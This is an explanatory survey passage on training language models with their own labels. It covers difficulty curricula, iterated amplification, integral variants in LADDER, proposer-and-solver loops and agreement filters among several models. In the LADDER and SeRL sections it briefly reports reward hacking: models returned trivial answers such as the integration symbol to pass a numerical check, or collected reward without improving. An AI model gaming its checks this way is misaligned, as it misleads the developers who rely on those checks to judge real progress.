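When problems have no difficulty ratings, researchers usually have a model attempt them and count its failures. Parashar and colleagues generated 20 answers to each question in GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, and split the questions into four groups by error rate. *GanitLLM* (2026), a project on mathematics in Bengali, used up to 32 attempts by larger models. *mR3* (2025), which trains models to judge other models' answers, ranked examples by how often a 20-billion-parameter model got them right and used length to break ties.

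All of these error rates depend on knowing the correct answers, so a developer can use them to sort labelled problems by difficulty but not to identify which unlabelled problems lie just beyond a model's ability.

An error rate also goes out of date as the model learns. Li, Chen and Lu (2026), in *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far*, tracked 1,495 GSM8K problems while training a model with 1.5 billion parameters, sampling 32 answers per problem at each of 14 points during training. The average pass rate rose from 66% to 80%. Of the 270 problems that began at medium difficulty, with a pass rate between 37.5% and 62.5%, only 56 were still in that range at the end. The ranking of problems by pass rate changed much less, with a correlation of 0.81 between the first and last measurements. An early ranking may therefore still order the problems reasonably well but be a poor guide to which ones are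 now of medium difficulty.

Some of their other figures probably overstate the change. Li and colleagues report that a problem's highest and lowest measured pass rates differed by 28 percentage points on average. But a problem with a constant pass rate of 50%, measured 14 times with 32 samples each time, would show a difference of about 30 points by chance.

### What the order adds when answers are known

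Most studies that train language models on mathematics problems of rising difficulty use correct answers at every level. The order of the problems can then only affect how much the model learns from the answers, whereas in the self-labelled loop it also affects how good the labels are.

There is good reason to expect the order of difficulty to matter in reinforcement learning. Many of these studies use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to the same problem and reinforces those that score better than the group's average. If all the answers are right, or all are wrong, none beats the average and none is reinforced. With eight samples, the chance of getting both right and wrong answers is 99% for a problem with a 50% pass rate, 57% for a pass rate of 10%, and only 8% for a pass rate of 1%. Early training on very hard problems is therefore mostly wasted,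 which is the concern behind the ordering in *GanitLLM*.

Parashar and colleagues compared several schedules on MATH and two other tasks. In Countdown, the model combines given numbers to reach a target, and in Blocksworld it plans how to rearrange stacks of blocks. They divided the training problems into four levels, from trivial to hard. A strict order finishes each level before starting the next. Their own method shifts gradually, using the formula

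weight of level *k* = exp(−(*x* − *k*)² / 2σ²), with *x* = 3 × (share of training completed)^β

The levels are numbered from 0 to 3, and the weights are scaled to add up to 1. During training, *x* moves from the easiest level to the hardest. A small σ keeps training close to one level at a time, and a β below 1 moves training past the easy problems sooner. With both set to 0.5, about 77% of the problems halfway through training are medium, 17% hard and 6% easy.

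The table gives the accuracy of a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. MATH level 5 was harder than anything in the training data.

| Training | MATH, hard | MATH, level 5 | Countdown, hard | Blocksworld, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6% | 8.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Hard problems only | 38.2% | 20.6% | 18.1% | 0.0% |
| All levels mixed | 46.3% | 25.7% | 18.1% | 21.1–26.3% |
| Strict order | 46.7% | 25.6% | 31.5% | 5.8% |
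| Gradual shift | 48.7% | 27.6% | 41.0% | 32.9% |

For MATH, including easier problems helped much more than putting them in order. Adding them to the hard ones raised accuracy on hard problems by 8 points, and shifting gradually from easy to hard added only another 2.4. In Countdown, it was the order that mattered. Strict ordering also made the model forget what it had learned first. Its accuracy on trivial Countdown problems was 58%, compared with 96% after mixed training. Lee and colleagues' rule of drawing half of each round's examples from earlier datasets guards against this forgetting.

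These gains are probably somewhat optimistic, because the last row reports the best of three settings for each task. The setting that worked best for MATH and Countdown scored only 10.5% on hard Blocksworld problems, well below mixed training. But the order of problems made a larger difference for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. It scored 22% on hard MATH problems after mixed training, slightly worse than with no training, and 34% after another gradual schedule.

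Parashar and colleagues also work out when a series of stages saves training data. In a three-stage series where each stage needs *c*² times as many samples as the one before and *c* = 1.4, the first two stages together need about 0.77 times as many samples as the last. The whole series therefore uses fewer samples than learning the hard task directly if direct learning would take more than 1.77 times as many samples as the last stage. Their example assumes a ratio of 1.8, so the proof does not show whether a real series would save samples.

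The step from medium to hard problems can also be too large. Li and colleagues tested this on GSM8K. During training, they re-measured the difficulty of each problem with eight attempts and used only the problems in a chosen range. They averaged the results over three runs.

| Problems used in training | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| All, without selection | 64.4% |
| All, in a fixed order from easy to hard | 65.2% |
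| 3 to 5 correct attempts out of 8 throughout | 64.5% |
| Increasingly hard, ending at 2 to 4 correct | 65.9% |
| The same, continued to 1 to 3 correct | 64.1% |

Training on moderately hard problems gave the best results in all three runs, and moving on to the hardest range undid the gain each time. The differences are small, and longer training may have caused some of the final drop, since progress had levelled off before the last change. A fixed order based on the original model's pass rates did almost as well as constantly re-measuring them, which suggests that out-of-date estimates matter less than one would expect from the turnover in medium problems.

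Mordig and colleagues found no reliable benefit from ordering problems from easy to hard. They trained several language models, with 0.6 to 9 billion parameters, on problems in five different orders, including hard to easy. Each order got the same number of training updates, and they tried both reinforcement learning and imitation of worked solutions. In one set of word problems, the models trained on problems that took one to five steps to solve and were then tested on problems that took up to 18. Before training, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters solved 3% of the problems that took 11 or more steps. After reinforcement learning, it solved 27% with random order and 28% with easy-to-hard order.

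Easy-to-hard generalization was therefore substantial in that test, but the order of the examples had almost no effect on it. Mordig and colleagues caution that order might still affect how quickly a model learns, or matter for larger models and less tidy problems. Other results are more favourable to easy-to-hard order. *mR3* got its best validation results with it, and *Provable Benefit of Curriculum in Transformer Tree-Reasoning Post-Training* found that gains on MATH grew with the level of the problems. The benefit seems to depend on whether the model would otherwise get too little signal from the harder problems, and many of the models that Mordig and colleagues used could already solve a fair share of their problems.

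### What the order adds when answers are missing

Even research on self-improvement often assumes that correct answers are available. *Better, Faster* (2026) makes this assumption and cites many earlier studies that did too. Its results were slightly worse when the model's own most common answers replaced the correct ones.

Qi and colleagues tested the effect of problem order when training with and without correct answers. They trained the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model on puzzles with two or three people, then on puzzles with four or five, and tested it on puzzles with two to eight. When there were no correct answers, the model judged its own solutions, and training made it more likely to produce the ones it accepted than the ones it rejected.

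| Training puzzles | Self-judged | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.0% | 31.0% |
| Easy only | 40.7% | 46.6% |
| Easy and harder, mixed | 41.1% | 48.8% |
| Easy, then harder | 44.8% | 53.3% |

Training on problems from easy to hard beat training on mixed difficulties by 3.7 points with self-judged solutions and by 4.5 points with correct answers. If starting easy helped mainly by producing cleaner labels, the gain should have been larger when the model had to make its own labels.

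Much of the gain may come from having a second round. The ordered model judged a new batch of solutions after its first round of training, while the mixed one trained only once. A model trained for two self-judged rounds on the easy puzzles alone reached 43.3%, 1.5 points below the ordered result. When the first round was self-judged and the second used correct answers, the model reached 53.2% with easy puzzles in the second round and 53.3% with harder ones.

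One run closely resembles the procedure for addition, with correct answers for the easy puzzles and the model's own judgements for the harder ones. The second stage changed accuracy from 46.6% to between 45.4% and 48.0%, depending on how strict the selection was. Using correct answers in that stage would have raised it to 53.3%. After the first stage, the model solved only 53% of puzzles with four or five people, far below the 98% accuracy that separated good labellers from bad ones in addition. Adding two people at once was probably too large a step, and adding one at a time might have worked better.

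A model that can reject some of its wrong answers does not need to be 98% accurate. Qi and colleagues suggest a minimum of about 30% on these puzzles, because the 4-billion-parameter model improved from 31% while a 1-billion-parameter model that started at 7.8% barely changed. They tested no model that started between those two, so the minimum could be anywhere from 8% to 31%. Whether a model improves may also depend on its size as much as its starting accuracy.

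Self-judged training helped less on ordinary mathematics. After one round on 20,000 prompts, without a difficulty schedule, the 4-billion-parameter model went from 75.8% to 77.4% on a selection of MATH problems and stayed at about 89% on GSM8K. Qi and colleagues think the model may have failed to tell sound solutions from plausible but flawed ones, although they could not rule out that the training prompts were too different from the tests.

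## Where the harder problems and their first answers come from

In backwards addition, adding a digit makes a sum harder, and the model can already solve most of the new sums. Most subjects lack these advantages, so a round usually needs a separate source of harder problems and a way to answer them better than the current model does in one attempt. Researchers have obtained better answers by splitting a problem into easier ones, or by letting the model work longer on a label than its student will work on the answer. Others have the model write its own problems, ideally ones whose answers a program can check.

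### Splitting a question into smaller ones

Iterated amplification builds each label out of answers to easier questions. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, describe a human expert, H, and a model, X, which at first answers at random. H breaks a question into smaller ones, puts each to a copy of X and combines the replies. X then trains to give the combined answer in one go, which makes it more useful to H on harder questions. Consulting a person about every training question would be expensive, so another model, H′, learns to do H's part. Four processes run in parallel:

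1. H answers a sample of questions with X's help, and the system records every subquestion H asks and every final answer H gives.
2. H′ trains on these records to imitate H.
3. H′ answers many more questions with X's help.
4. X trains on the questions and answers from H′.

The team tried this on five algorithmic tasks, using a hand-written program as H. In one task, a table gives each of 64 items a successor, and the model has to work out where an item ends up after up to 63 moves. For 13 moves, H queries X for the item's position after 6 moves, queries it again for the position 6 moves later, then looks up the last move in the table. X learned the answers for 6 moves in the same way, from pairs of questions about 3 moves. Only the table lookups are guaranteed to be correct. Other tasks included finding the shortest path through a network and working out a variable's value from a chain of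 definitions.

X learned all five tasks in at most modestly more training steps than a model trained on correct answers, although each question took about twice as much computation. X needed much less supervision, with 6,000 to 24,000 consultations of H per task instead of tens of millions of examples with correct answers, because splitting a question is much easier to imitate than answering it.

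Amplification still needed a difficulty schedule. Problem size rose from 8 to 64 during training, and the model trained on correct answers needed the same schedule to learn in a reasonable time. The size increased whenever X reproduced at least 85% of its own training labels. Measuring this requires no ground truth, unlike the test accuracy that set the faster schedule for addition.

Some accuracy can be lost when the answers to the subquestions are combined. Christiano and colleagues require only that H and several copies of X together do better than one copy alone, even if ten copies are just 10% better. But mistakes add up as questions get harder. An answer for 13 moves is wrong if either of the answers for 6 moves is wrong, and X is always somewhat less accurate than the labels it learns from.

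An answer for 32 to 63 moves depends on 16 answers for two or three moves. If those short answers are 99% accurate, with independent mistakes and no other errors, the long answers are about 85% accurate. If the short answers are 99.9% accurate, the long ones are about 98% accurate. X therefore has to be nearly perfect at each level for the next level's labels to be reliable.

The experiments don't test whether people can split up real tasks, since a program did the splitting. Christiano and colleagues think people often can. In their example, someone compares two designs for a transit system by asking separately about costs, usefulness and risks. The training questions would also have to cover every subquestion H might ask. A task like Christiano's textbook on general relativity, where the understanding may not fit into any one part, would be much harder to split.

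### Writing easier versions of a hard problem

A model can also practise on easier problems instead of combining their answers. In *LADDER*, Simonds and Yoshiyama (2025) gave a language model integrals it could not solve and asked it for easier variants, then for easier variants of those. Simple requests produced repetitive problems, so the team suggested several changes in each prompt, such as lowering an exponent, and asked for ten variants at a time. They also told the model to think like particular mathematicians.

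The model then trained on the variants by reinforcement learning. Nobody supplied the answers, but a proposed integral is easy to check numerically. A program picked five random points, computed the integral of the original function over a short interval around each, and accepted the solution if it matched those values to within 1%. Models could exploit this check by returning trivial answers, such as the integration symbol itself, until the team added filters.

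The main experiment trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on about 5,000 variants of ten university-level integrals, then tested it on 100 other university-level integrals.

| Training | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| None, one attempt | 1% |
| None, best of ten attempts | 2% |
| The 10 original problems | at most 3%, then 0% |
| About 5,000 variants of them | 82% |

Simonds and Yoshiyama chose problems that GPT-4o could solve and the Llama model could not, so the starting accuracy was close to zero. They credit the improvement to the gradual range of difficulty, which is plausible because a model that almost never succeeds gets almost no reward to learn from. But the successful run also had about 500 times as many problems, and accuracy rose with the number of variants. A run on thousands of problems as hard as the originals would separate the effect of difficulty from the effect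 of the number of problems.

The difficulty of the variants was also hard to control. About 8% of them were effectively unsolvable, and many others were harder than the problems they came from. The paper's own example of a series of ever simpler integrals shows the problem:

(*x*² + 1) / (*x*⁴ + 2*x*² + 1) → *x*² / (*x*⁴ + 1) → 1 / (*x*² + 1) → 1 / *x*²

The first denominator is (*x*² + 1)², so the original function simplifies to 1 / (*x*² + 1), the same as the third. The second function, which was meant to be easier, is much harder to integrate than either. The method still worked because the model earned no reward on variants it could not solve, so those variants mostly wasted computation.

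A 7-billion-parameter model improved from 50% to 73% on the 2025 qualifying exam of the MIT Integration Bee, a student competition, after training on 9,000 variants of problems from earlier years. The exam has only 20 questions, so the gain is between four and five questions. Simonds and Yoshiyama then trained the model separately on variants of each question it still got wrong and report a score of 90%. This score counts a question as solved if any answer during the extra training passed a numerical check, so it is not comparable with a score from single attempts.

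LADDER generates its variants once, before training, so the gains come from one long round and not from a series.

### Working longer on the label

A model that gets a problem wrong when it has to answer immediately can often solve it step by step. The step-by-step answer can then be the label for training the model to answer immediately. The game-playing program AlphaZero improved in a similar way, by searching many moves ahead and training its network to choose good moves without the search.

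Zhang and Parkes (2023), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning is a Policy Improvement Operator*, applied the idea to addition with the digits in their ordinary order. They taught a 582-million-parameter model to answer a sum directly, and also to simplify it by one step, by adding the last two digits, removing them and stating the shorter sum. After training on correct sums of up to six digits, the model could simplify seven-digit sums almost perfectly but was poor at answering them directly.

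A round for seven-digit sums runs as follows, with 4815162 + 3742905 as the example.

1. **Simplify.** The last digits give 2 + 5 = 7 and leave 481516 + 374290. The model simplifies four more times, leaving 48151 + 37429, then 4815 + 3742 + 1 (with a carried 1), then 481 + 374, and finally 48 + 37.
2. **Guess.** After each simplification, the model answers the remaining sum directly and attaches the digits it has already found. Suppose it gets the longest remaining sum wrong and the other four right. It then has one guess of 8557067 and four of 8558067.
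3. **Vote.** The most common guess, 8558067, becomes the provisional label.
4. **Cross-check.** The model solves 3742905 + 4815162 in the same way. If the two results differ, both problems are dropped.
5. **Train.** The model learns to write 8558067 directly, along with the answers to about 3,000 other seven-digit sums and a smaller number of shorter ones. It also trains on single simplifications that have passed a similar cross-check.
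6. **Advance.** Once the model answers at least 75% of test sums directly and simplifies all of them correctly, it moves on to eight digits.

Each label takes about 20 outputs from the model, while the trained student needs only one. A mistake in a simplification spoils only the guesses that follow it, but a mistake in the first one spoils all five, and then only the cross-check can catch it. Labels that the model wrote directly had extremely high error rates. Simplification reduced the errors, and the vote and then the cross-check reduced them further.

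The model taught itself sums of 7 to 28 digits in 22 rounds, then failed to complete the round for 29. Zhang and Parkes attribute the failure to accumulated errors. The final model was at least 98% accurate up to 29 digits, but only 88% at 30 digits and 52% at 32, and it got no sums right at 35 digits or more. A smaller model, with 300 million parameters, needed correct sums of up to 8 digits and reached 24. A second run of the larger model, given correct sums of only up to 5 digits, reached 21, so the stopping point varies considerably.

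Lee and colleagues later reached 100 digits by writing the numbers backwards, without any step-by-step labels. A better format, where one is available, may therefore help more than extra work on the labels, although the two experiments also used different models and amounts of data.

Extra work can also improve training data that contains no questions. In *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025) had a model with 1.1 billion parameters write out "latent thoughts", the background knowledge and reasoning that might lie behind each passage of a mathematical text. The next model trained on both the passages and the thoughts, then wrote new thoughts for the following round.

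The model wrote four candidate thoughts for each passage and picked one at random, with chances proportional to this weight:

weight = (probability of the thought and the passage together) / (probability of writing that thought after seeing the passage)

A thought gets a high weight if it is plausible on its own and makes the passage easier to predict. The denominator corrects for thoughts the model would write anyway. The passage is real text, so every round includes some information that did not come from the model. In tests with one, two, four and eight candidates, results improved steadily as the number of candidates increased.

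In one experiment, each round started from the same base model and the same text, so any improvement had to come from the thoughts. Accuracy on MATH rose for three rounds, and for a fourth when the model was also trained on the MATH problems themselves. Accuracy on the easier word problems of GSM8K fell over the rounds when the model saw only a few examples in its prompt, but not when it was trained on GSM8K. Ruan and colleagues suspect that so much mathematical text weakened the model's understanding of ordinary language.

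This process started from a set of thoughts that GPT-4o-mini, a much stronger model, had written. The texts did not get harder from round to round. The experiment therefore shows that a model's labels can improve over several rounds, but not that they would stay good on harder material.

### Problems a model writes for itself

Iterated amplification and latent thoughts both need someone to supply the questions or the text. In a proposer and solver loop, one model writes problems and another model, or another copy of the same one, tries to solve them. The solver attempts each problem several times, and its results determine the proposer's reward. The proposer learns to write problems of a useful difficulty, which rises as the solver improves.

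R-Zero, which Huang and colleagues introduced in 2025, trains the two models in turn and keeps one fixed while the other learns. Its reward for the proposer, as *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) gives it, is

reward = 1 − 2 × |*p* − ½|

where *p* is the share of the solver's attempts that give its most common answer. R-Zero also subtracts a penalty for repetitive questions. The reward is highest when half the attempts agree. If agreement reflected correctness, this would be a sensible target, because a solver that is right half the time produces the most even mixture of good and bad answers to learn from.

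Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, instead give the proposer a reward of 1 − *s*, where *s* is the share of attempts on which the solver succeeds. The proposer gets nothing if the solver always succeeds or always fails. The table compares the two rewards for eight attempts and leaves out R-Zero's penalty for repetition.

| Attempts out of 8 that agree (R-Zero) or succeed (Absolute Zero) | R-Zero | Absolute Zero |
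|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.875 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 |

In Absolute Zero, the proposer's average reward is highest for problems that are hard but not extremely so. The reward rises as the solver succeeds less often, but it is zero if every attempt fails, which is a risk with problems the solver almost never gets right. If the solver succeeds with probability *s* on each of *n* attempts, the average reward is (1 − *s*) − (1 − *s*)^*n*. This is highest when *s* is about 26% for eight attempts and about 17% for sixteen.

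The two systems differ more in where the labels come from. In Absolute Zero, a single model plays both roles, and every problem involves a short computer program. The proposer might write a program that reverses a list and doubles the even numbers, with [3, 4, 5] as its input. Python runs the program and returns [5, 8, 3], which becomes the correct answer. If the solver predicts this output in two of eight attempts, the proposer receives a reward of 0.75. The solver receives 1 for each correct prediction and -0.5 for each wrong but properly formatted one. In other problems, the solver has to find a missing input or write the program itself.

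Such a label stays correct however hard the program is for the solver. Zhao and colleagues found that training on these programs also raised average mathematics scores by 10.9 points for a general 7-billion-parameter model and 15.2 for one specialised in code. Larger models gained more. Proposing and solving alternate throughout training, so the method has no separate rounds to compare with those of the other methods.

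R-Zero has no such check. It labels each question with the solver's most common answer, even though the proposer also supplies one. The proposer earns the most for questions on which only half of the solver's attempts match that label. A badly worded question with two reasonable answers could split the attempts evenly and earn full reward, even if the solver learns nothing from it. Wrong labels should also become more common as the questions get harder, unless the solver improves just as fast.

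The difficulty of generated questions can rise quickly. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025), which built its system on R-Zero's code, alternated between training the proposer for 5 steps and the solver for 10 until the solver had trained for 100 steps. The solver's accuracy reward dropped sharply each time new questions arrived, which shows that the questions were harder for the solver. The drop doesn't show whether the questions' labels were still correct.

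*SeRL* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also used majority-vote labels but did not reward the model for writing problems. The researchers gave the model 500 problems from MATH as examples, without the answers, and later added some of its own recent problems to the prompts. A filter removed problems that were near-copies, had an unsuitable length or referred to pictures. It also removed problems where the share of attempts giving the most common answer was too high or too low. Without this last check, the model learned to collect reward without improving.

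The gains lasted for three rounds on MATH-500, a test of 500 problems.

| Training | Llama, 3 billion parameters | Qwen, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.6% | 74.2% |
| SeRL, round 1 | 48.6% | 74.2% |
| SeRL, round 2 | 50.4% | 74.8% |
| SeRL, round 3 | 52.6% | 75.8% |
| 7,500 problems with correct answers, one round | 49.7% | 74.8% |

Training on self-written problems eventually gave better results than training on human-written problems with correct answers, after two rounds for the Llama model and three for the Qwen model. But the training with correct answers lasted only one round, and it was slightly ahead for both models when the two methods were compared after one round each. The Qwen model's total gain was only eight more problems solved out of 500. The Llama model gained more, but its scores on university mathematics and on problems with tables fell slightly in the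 third round.

A related method, which had the model grade its own answers against written criteria instead of taking a vote, did much worse. The Llama model's score on MATH-500 fell to 32.7% over three rounds. Fang and colleagues suggest that such a small model grades its own work poorly, but the training algorithm was also different, so the grading may not be the only cause.

### Newer proposer and solver loops

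Some systems keep R-Zero's voted labels but change how they choose problems. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) also rewards the proposer when several versions of the solver disagree with one another. *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization* (2026) does not train the proposer at all. Neither change gives the solver an outside source of correct answers.

Others use an outside check, as Absolute Zero did. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, concludes that proposer and solver loops work very well where a program can verify the answers, as in formal theorem proving. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) is promising because it combines outside checks with many rounds. Its proposer writes an optimisation problem as a story, together with a mathematical formulation and code. The reward comes from external checks of the formulation and code, not from the solver's own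 votes.

That system ran for 15 rounds. In each round, the current solver tried every verified problem eight times, and the system discarded the problems the solver got right every time or never. Half of the solver's training problems came from the hardest of the remaining groups, 30% from the middle and 20% from the easiest. A problem's label doesn't depend on how well the solver can do it, but any mistake in the external checks would still pass into training.

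The table summarises where each system gets its labels and how reliable those labels are likely to be on harder problems. The last column is a judgement based on how each system works, not a measurement.

| System | Source of the label | Problems it favours | Labels on harder problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Zero | Solver's majority vote | About half the attempts agree | Likely to get worse |
| SeRL | Solver's majority vote | Agreement within set limits | Likely to get worse, but the filter removes the most divided votes |
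| Absolute Zero | Running a program | Solved occasionally | Stay correct |
| *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* | External checks of formulation and code | Solved 1 to 7 times out of 8 | As reliable as the checks |

Many subjects have no program that can check an answer. One alternative is to give the labeller information that the solver doesn't have. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) describes two systems that do this with documents. SPICE writes both the questions and the reference answers from a document. In DARC, the teacher and the student are the same model, but only the teacher has the source document. This lets the teacher give better answers without being a better model, but only to questions the documents help answer.

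## Keeping only the answers that several models agree on

SeRL discarded problems on which the solver's votes were too divided, and this step can also serve as a filter on its own. Several models, or several samples from one model, answer each new problem. The filter keeps the problem only if enough of the answers match, and the shared answer becomes the pseudo-label. Nobody has to know the right answer, so a developer can use the filter in subjects where no program can check answers.

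For multiplication, Lee and colleagues trained five models and kept an example only if at least four produced the same output, including the written steps. For finding paths through mazes, they trained three models and required all three to agree.

### Several samples or several models

Sampling one model repeatedly takes little compute, but all the samples come from the same weights. Suppose a model has learned to skip a step whenever a number has six digits. Sampling again changes some of its random choices but not the faulty rule, so the samples can agree on a wrong answer.

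Models trained with different random seeds start from different weights and usually see their training examples in a different order. They may all learn to multiply five-digit numbers correctly, but that training doesn't determine what they do with six digits. Their mistakes on six-digit problems therefore tend to differ, while the right answer is the same for all of them. Lee and colleagues found that models trained on the same data with different seeds varied widely in accuracy on longer multiplications.

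They also tested how separate the five models have to be. In the main version, each model trained on its own set of new problems in every round. When all five shared one set, they did worse on multiplications longer than those in their training data. Starting all five from the same labelled data made little difference. A single model trained on five times as many unfiltered answers did worse than one trained on the usual number, so the benefit didn't come from having more data.

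Repeated samples from one model can often agree on a wrong answer. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed answers to GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, answered each question 50 times. At least 80% of the samples agreed on 77% of the questions, and the agreed answer was wrong for 48% of those questions. Samples from the smaller GPT-4.1 mini agreed less often but were about as accurate. Some GPQA questions may have wrong answer keys, so the true error rate is probably somewhat lower.

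Training on consensus answers can make a model worse. In *Efficient Learning for Product Attributes with Compact Multimodal Models* (2025), a small model produced seven answers per example and then trained on the consensus. Its accuracy fell, possibly because the seven answers were so similar that the consensus mostly repeated the model's own biases.

Using different random seeds also has limits, especially for large pretrained models. In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) measured how much pooling the predictions of a group of models improves on the group's average member. This improvement reflects errors on which the models disagree, but not errors they all share. The more training the models shared before they separated, the less they disagreed. Lee and colleagues trained their small networks from scratch, but five fine-tuned copies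 of one large model share nearly all of their training.

### How agreement raises purity

Suppose five models answer independently and each has a 31% chance of being right on every problem. The chance that at least four are right is

5 × 0.31⁴ × 0.69 + 0.31⁵ ≈ 0.035

so only about 3.5% of problems pass the filter with the right answer. Purity depends on how many also pass with a wrong one. If the wrong answers are scattered over many possibilities, four models will almost never give the same one. The danger is a tempting wrong answer that every model is drawn to. The same formula gives the chance that it passes.

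| Chance that a model gives the tempting wrong answer | Kept with the right answer | Kept with the wrong answer | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.5% | 0.05% | 99% |
| 20% | 3.5% | 0.7% | 84% |
| 31% | 3.5% | 3.5% | 50% |
| 40% | 3.5% | 8.7% | 29% |

The filter can therefore produce mostly correct labels from models that are usually wrong, if their errors are scattered, though in the first row it discards over 96% of the problems to do so. When one wrong answer is common enough, as in the last row, the labels that pass are less accurate than a single model's answers, which would be right 31% of the time.

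Requiring more votes does not solve this, because it favours whichever answer is already more common. If all five models have to agree, purity rises from 98.7% to 99.7% in the first row but falls from 29% to 22% in the last, and only 0.3% of problems pass with the right answer. If three votes were enough instead of four, 17.7% of problems would pass with the right answer, and purity in the first row would be 95%.

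Real filters usually keep more problems than this calculation suggests, because some problems are easier than others. Suppose each model is right 94% of the time on an easy quarter of the problems and 10% of the time on the rest. Each model's average accuracy is still 31%, but about 24% of all problems now pass with the right answer, seven times as many as before, because the four models tend to be right on the same problems.

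### Multiplication and the length filter

Lee and colleagues trained their first five models on correct answers for numbers of up to five digits. When the models multiplied a five-digit number by a six-digit one, they were right 31% of the time on average, but the answers that at least four of them agreed on were right 93.3% of the time.

That comparison used the models before any self-labelling. In the actual loop, they labelled five-by-six-digit problems only after several rounds on problems with one six-digit number and a shorter one. They should have been more accurate by then, so the 93.3% shows how well voting can work on poor answers, not the share of correct labels in a typical round.

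Voting considerably raised accuracy on six-by-six-digit problems. Without a filter, accuracy was only 13.7% at round 7, counting the initial training as round 1.

A second filter, based on length, also helped, though less than voting. It discards any output that is much shorter than the longest one in the same batch. For multiplication, the cut-off was a difference of 10 characters. This can catch an answer that skips a step. In the paper's example of multiplying two four-digit numbers, a step and its running total take up 15 characters, so an output that lacks one is short enough to be discarded.

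Using both filters gave near-perfect accuracy on six-by-six-digit problems at round 7 and on nine-by-nine-digit problems at round 31. The two filters probably complement each other. The length filter can catch a skipped step even when four models agree on the result, and other models are likely to disagree with an answer that has the right length but a wrong digit.

For addition in the ordinary digit order, the length filter alone kept accuracy above 98% up to 70 digits. The model started with correct sums of up to 10 digits and went through 60 rounds, with a cut-off of two digits. The filter adds almost no computation, while voting among five models requires training all five in every round.

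The length filter misses some errors. A correct sum of two 20-digit numbers has either 20 or 21 digits, so a 21-digit answer that has lost one digit still looks normal. The filter also works only on tasks where correct answers have similar lengths, unlike history questions, where a short answer may be correct.

Voting also worked on mazes. Models trained on paths of up to 9 moves eventually handled paths of 30, while accuracy collapsed without a filter. Voting did about as well as a program that checked each path exactly. Mazes and multiplication suit the method because a long answer can go wrong in many ways, and models agree only when their entire answers match.

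### How often language models share wrong answers

Language models agree on wrong answers much more often than they would by chance. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models on the public leaderboard HELM and 349 on another run by Hugging Face. For questions that both models in a pair got wrong, they counted how often the two had chosen the same wrong option. Ding made a similar comparison between GPT-4.1 and three of Anthropic's Claude models.

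| Models compared | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| HELM, 71 models | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face, 349 models | 42% | 13% |
| GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 | 67% | 31% |
| GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71% | 38% |
| GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 | 50% | 27% |

The last three rows are based on only 12 to 15 questions each, and the result for Opus could be due to chance. Ding's chance figures account for each model's bias toward certain option letters.

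The figure is even higher on a legal benchmark. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated how many independent votes a group of models is worth. If *k* models have an average correlation of *r* between their errors, the formula is

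effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

Kohli had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between models was 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise that total above about 2.6. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) similarly concludes that when errors are correlated, some error remains however large the committee is.

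Kohli's results are still fairly encouraging for using agreement as a filter. All nine models agreed on 319 of 1,000 items, and 90.9% of those answers were right. That is below the 99.99% expected from independent models, but well above the accuracy of a single model, which was about 68%. A majority vote on every item reached just 72%, no better than the best single model, so agreement was much more useful for choosing which labels to keep than for answering every question. Some of the apparent errors are debatable, because the correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, and people often disagreed.

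Choosing models from different developers helps somewhat. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which labels products for online shops, the correlation between judges' errors was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. The 21 judges, some of which were the same model with a different prompt, were worth about 2.6 independent votes. Adding a model from a new family helped more than adding a new prompt.

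More accurate models may share more of their errors. Kim and colleagues found this even after accounting for developer, design and size, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend. Agreement could therefore become weaker evidence that an answer is correct as a chain moves to stronger teachers. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found a more hopeful trend in which larger models disagreed less, but the errors that disagreement missed shrank even faster, so disagreement revealed a growing share of the total error. However, they measured predictions of the next piece of text, and their groups often consisted of models that differed only in random seed. It is unclear which trend would dominate when a chain's teachers label hard problems.

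Most of these measurements come from multiple-choice questions, on which models can easily agree by accident. If five models guess at random among four options, at least four of them will match on about 6% of questions. On yes-or-no questions, at least four will match 37.5% of the time, and half of those shared answers will be wrong. Shared errors should be rarer when the answer is a long number or a full derivation. A trial vote on the hardest seed data would show how many wrong answers pass.

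### What the filter does to the training set

The filter mostly keeps easy problems. In the example where a quarter of the problems are easy, only about 1 in 700 of the correct labels it keeps is for a hard problem. If every model also gives the same wrong answer to a hard problem 40% of the time, overall purity is still 79%, but fewer than 1% of the labels kept for hard problems are right. Overall purity can therefore be high even when the labels are almost all wrong on the problems the model most needs to learn.

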